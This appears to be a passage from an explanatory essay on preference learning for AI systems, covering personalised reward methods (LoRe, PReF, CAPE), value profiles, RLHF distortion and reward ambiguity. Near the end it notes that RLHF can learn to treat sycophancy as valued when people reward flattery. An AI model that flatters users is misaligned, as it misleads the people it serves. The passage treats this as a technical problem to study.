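LoRe does this with a small set of basic reward functions, which it learns together with the weights of the people in its training data. A new person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a few comparisons are enough for a rough estimate. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 643 PRISM participants who were not in the training data. With about four examples from each, it predicted 71% of their other choices, compared with 61% for a single reward model shared by everyone. The gain was smaller for the Reddit summaries, where LoRe predicted 66–67% of choices with 50 examples per person, versus 60–64% for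 the shared model.

Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people. A method that uses only four such answers from a new user must therefore infer nearly everything else about that user from other people's data.

PReF, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, also combines basic reward functions. On PRISM, using more than six brought little improvement. In a test, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of replies. PReF learned each person's preferences from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, one reply was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to that person. People chose the adapted reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). PReF had learned its basic functions from simulated users, so data from real people might have given better results.

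One PReF simulation, with 84 possible users who each had two traits from a list of 14, shows why so few answers can be enough. Identifying one of 84 users takes 6.4 bits, so seven perfectly reliable and well-chosen answers would be enough. PReF's replies beat the original model's 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. A reward model trained separately for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

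The saving depends on the new user resembling the people in the training data. If Alice cares strongly about something that none of the basic functions measure, more answers will only bring Rob closer to the best approximation those functions allow. An accuracy of 71% on ordinary chats is also weak evidence of how well a method has learned what she would want in an emergency.

### What choosing the questions saves

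Suppose Alice would pay up to some amount between $0 and $1,024 to avoid a long delay. If she answers reliably, Rob can find her limit to within a dollar by asking ten questions, each of which halves the remaining range. If he asked about random amounts instead, he would need about 2,000 questions. If a quarter of her answers were wrong, regardless of the amount he asked about, he could in principle still find her limit with not many more than 53 well-chosen questions.

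Choosing questions well saves much less if she makes more mistakes on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Questions near her limit are the most useful, but her answers to them are nearly random. Halving the error then takes about four times as many answers even with the best questions, so choosing well can only reduce the total by a fixed factor.

PReF asks the user about the pair of replies for which its prediction is most uncertain. With pairs chosen this way, 15 answers worked as well as more than 40 answers about random pairs. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller reduction with a method called CAPE, which asks directly about criteria such as conversational tone. Five chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Random questions were probably more informative for CAPE because each was about a single criterion,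 while two random replies may not differ in any way the user cares about.

CAPE learns beforehand which preferences tend to occur together. If a user says she dislikes a conversational tone, it next asks whether she wants formal definitions. If she likes that tone, it asks about humour instead. It also infers preferences it never asked about. Bose and colleagues tested it on simulated users with medical, mathematical, social and everyday questions. They scored replies on a scale where 0% is a reply written without knowledge of the user's preferences and 100% is one written with full knowledge. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8%, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%.

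However, assuming that every user had average preferences gave about 75.5% without any questions, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points.

### What a good prior saves

Alice has less to tell Rob if it can already predict much of what she wants, as in the earlier example of her 1,000 verdicts. If Rob gives her true profile a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, identifying it takes about ten bits, or at least 53 answers that are right 75% of the time. She still has to answer many questions if her values are unusual. If Rob gives her profile a prior probability of one in a billion, identifying it takes about 30 bits, or at least 159 such answers.

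The prior can also include other information about the person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that ranks replies using only a written profile of the user's past content. On data from Amazon, Yelp and Google, it matched the best of the methods that learned from each user's own comparisons.

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much of a person's outlook fits into a short text. One language model read examples of a person's ratings and wrote a *value profile*, a description of the values that seemed to explain them. A second model predicted the person's other ratings from this profile. The researchers compared its prediction error with its error when it had no information about the person and when it had the original examples. On the four larger datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the examples.

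They also tried using a few shared profiles for everybody. Assigning each person to one of two profiles, which takes one bit, kept 60% of the useful information on the toxicity ratings and 51% on the opinion polls. With eight profiles, or three bits, the predictions on these datasets were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. But shared profiles captured much less of the variation in hate speech ratings and moral judgements, either because people differ in more ways there or because the method failed to find the right profiles.

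These few bits are enough only because the model has already learned to interpret the profiles, from pretraining and from many other people's ratings.

### What written principles leave unsettled

A written statement can carry far more information than a comparison. English text contains very roughly one bit per letter, so 100 words may carry about 500 bits, as much as 2,600 comparisons whose answers are 75% reliable. Developers also write one set of principles for everyone. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, a model used a written list of principles to judge how harmful replies were, replacing human labels for harmlessness. The list can be short if the model can already interpret words like "harmful" much as people do.

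But people often can't put everything they want into words. PRISM's participants had written instructions for how a model should respond to them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, judged by a language model, replies that followed these instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. The value profiles also predicted ratings less well than the examples they summarised.

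Suppose Alice asks Rob to be honest and kind, and then shows it a bad poem she has written. Her instruction doesn't settle how much criticism she wants. Rob has to guess from what people usually mean by such instructions, and may guess wrong even though it understands both words. If she chose between a blunt review and a gentle one, her choice would help settle the question for poems, though perhaps not for her business plan.

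### Representing a whole population

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that RLHF faces an "alignment trilemma", in which no method can represent diverse human values, stay robust when conditions change and remain computationally feasible all at once. They say that current practice uses 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, while true global representation needs 10 to 100 million. They also say that the number of operations needed to achieve both good representation and robustness grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the context.

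Their own definition of representation doesn't support these figures. It requires only that the estimated value of a model's behaviour be within ε of the average value people give it. For ratings from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 38,000 people is enough to estimate that average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Comparing many possible behaviours takes a larger sample, but the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of behaviours.

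The definition also doesn't account for diversity. If 90% of people rate a model at 1 and the other 10% rate it at 0, an estimate of 0.9 counts as perfectly representative, even though the model fails everyone in the minority.

The exponential requirement has a similar problem. Sahoo and colleagues define robustness as acceptable performance with high *probability* over possible disturbances, which can be tested by sampling, as the accountant did. About 3,000 random tests are enough to check for a failure rate of one in 1,000. But their argument for the exponential requirement is about getting the best result under the *worst* disturbance, which can be much harder. They call their arguments "complexity sketches" and accept that worst-case reasoning may overstate the requirements.

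Their concern about who supplies the labels is more convincing. The Reddit dataset has far more than 10,000 comparisons, but 40 people made them. Another million comparisons from the same workers would measure those workers' preferences more precisely but would not represent anyone else's.

### Comparisons leave out how much people care

Even a perfectly representative sample may not reveal which reply is best for people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show this for people who each assign replies their own utilities from 0 to 1 and choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose the reply they prefer. With β = 10, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 almost always picks the first. If the values differ by only 0.1, the person picks the reply they prefer 73% of the time.

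Suppose 32% of users value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 68% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. When people compare A with another reply, the minority nearly always choose A, and the majority choose it 27% of the time. A therefore wins about half its comparisons, as does every other reply. But A's average value across all users is 0.32, more than four times the 0.068 average of each other reply.

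If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell A from the other replies, however many people take part. With 100 replies to choose from, a random guess would pick A only 1% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person and many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

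(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 for β = 10. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of replies that no other allowed mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. For RLHF, the distortion can be larger but is at most about 25 if training can change the model without restriction. Developers normally keep the model close to its original version, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. This is because RLHF fits one set of scores to everybody's choices. If some replies appear in few comparisons, it may rank them badly in order to fit the common ones.

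Asking each person several questions could help. In the example, somebody who chooses A over one reply is more likely to choose it over another, so a method that tracks who gave which answer could detect the minority's strong preference. Standard RLHF doesn't use these patterns, and the same lower bound applies to it. Developers could also ask how strongly people feel, but people use rating scales differently and may exaggerate to influence the result.

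### Different rewards that fit the same answers

Suppose Alice rates two replies at 0.2 and 0.1, while Rob rates them at 0.9 and 0.8. Both differences are 0.1, so under the Bradley–Terry model Rob predicts her choices perfectly. But their ratings of each reply are 0.7 apart, so they would badly fail Nayebi's criterion for agreement. No number of comparisons between replies to the same prompt would reveal this. As *PerSPL* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to both scores leaves the predicted choice unchanged but affects comparisons across prompts.

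Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study such ambiguities for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. They call an ambiguity harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Rob's error is harmless if Rob only has to choose between the two replies, but it matters if Rob must also decide whether either is good enough to send. Asking Alice to compare each reply with sending nothing would help Rob decide that.

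Observing behaviour creates another ambiguity. Suppose Alice regularly takes a train that is late half the time. She may value arriving on time at 1 and arriving late at 0, or she may value both at 0.5. The average is the same, so her choice of train doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the train becomes 90% punctual, its value is 0.9 in the first case and still 0.5 in the second. Rob could therefore infer a reward that explains all her past choices and still predict new ones wrongly. Watching her choose between trains with different records, or asking whether she minds being late, would settle the question.

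### Whether a choice reflects a value or a mistake

People also make systematic mistakes, and Rob has to separate these from their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and so has nothing more to learn by watching, any reward function fits the behaviour with the right planner.

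Three explanations fit everything Alice does:

- She wants nothing in particular and simply acts as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations are among the simplest, so preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out. A short program can construct each of them from a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic account has to describe her aims and biases separately, which takes more information. Reversing both the aims and the planner in that account gives another explanation of about the same complexity, with opposite values. This argument depends on which programming language one uses to measure simplicity, so it is less rigorous than the result that any reward fits.

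The same problem affects the count of bits per label. If Alice's answers are right 25% of the time, they carry as much information as answers that are right 75% of the time, since Rob can reverse them. But the answers alone don't show which case applies. After thousands of comparisons, Rob could be almost certain of her profile or of its opposite, depending on whether it assumes that she usually picks what she prefers.

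The Bradley–Terry model makes that assumption, which is reasonable for most choices but fails where people are predictably wrong, for instance when they reward sycophancy. RLHF then treats flattery as something they value, and further ratings only make the reward model more confident of this. To correct the error, developers have to decide that some choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a decision a *normative assumption* and show that observation alone can't supply it. They also note that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. An AI could learn to predict judgements of irrationality, but someone would still have to tell it to trust them over the original choices.
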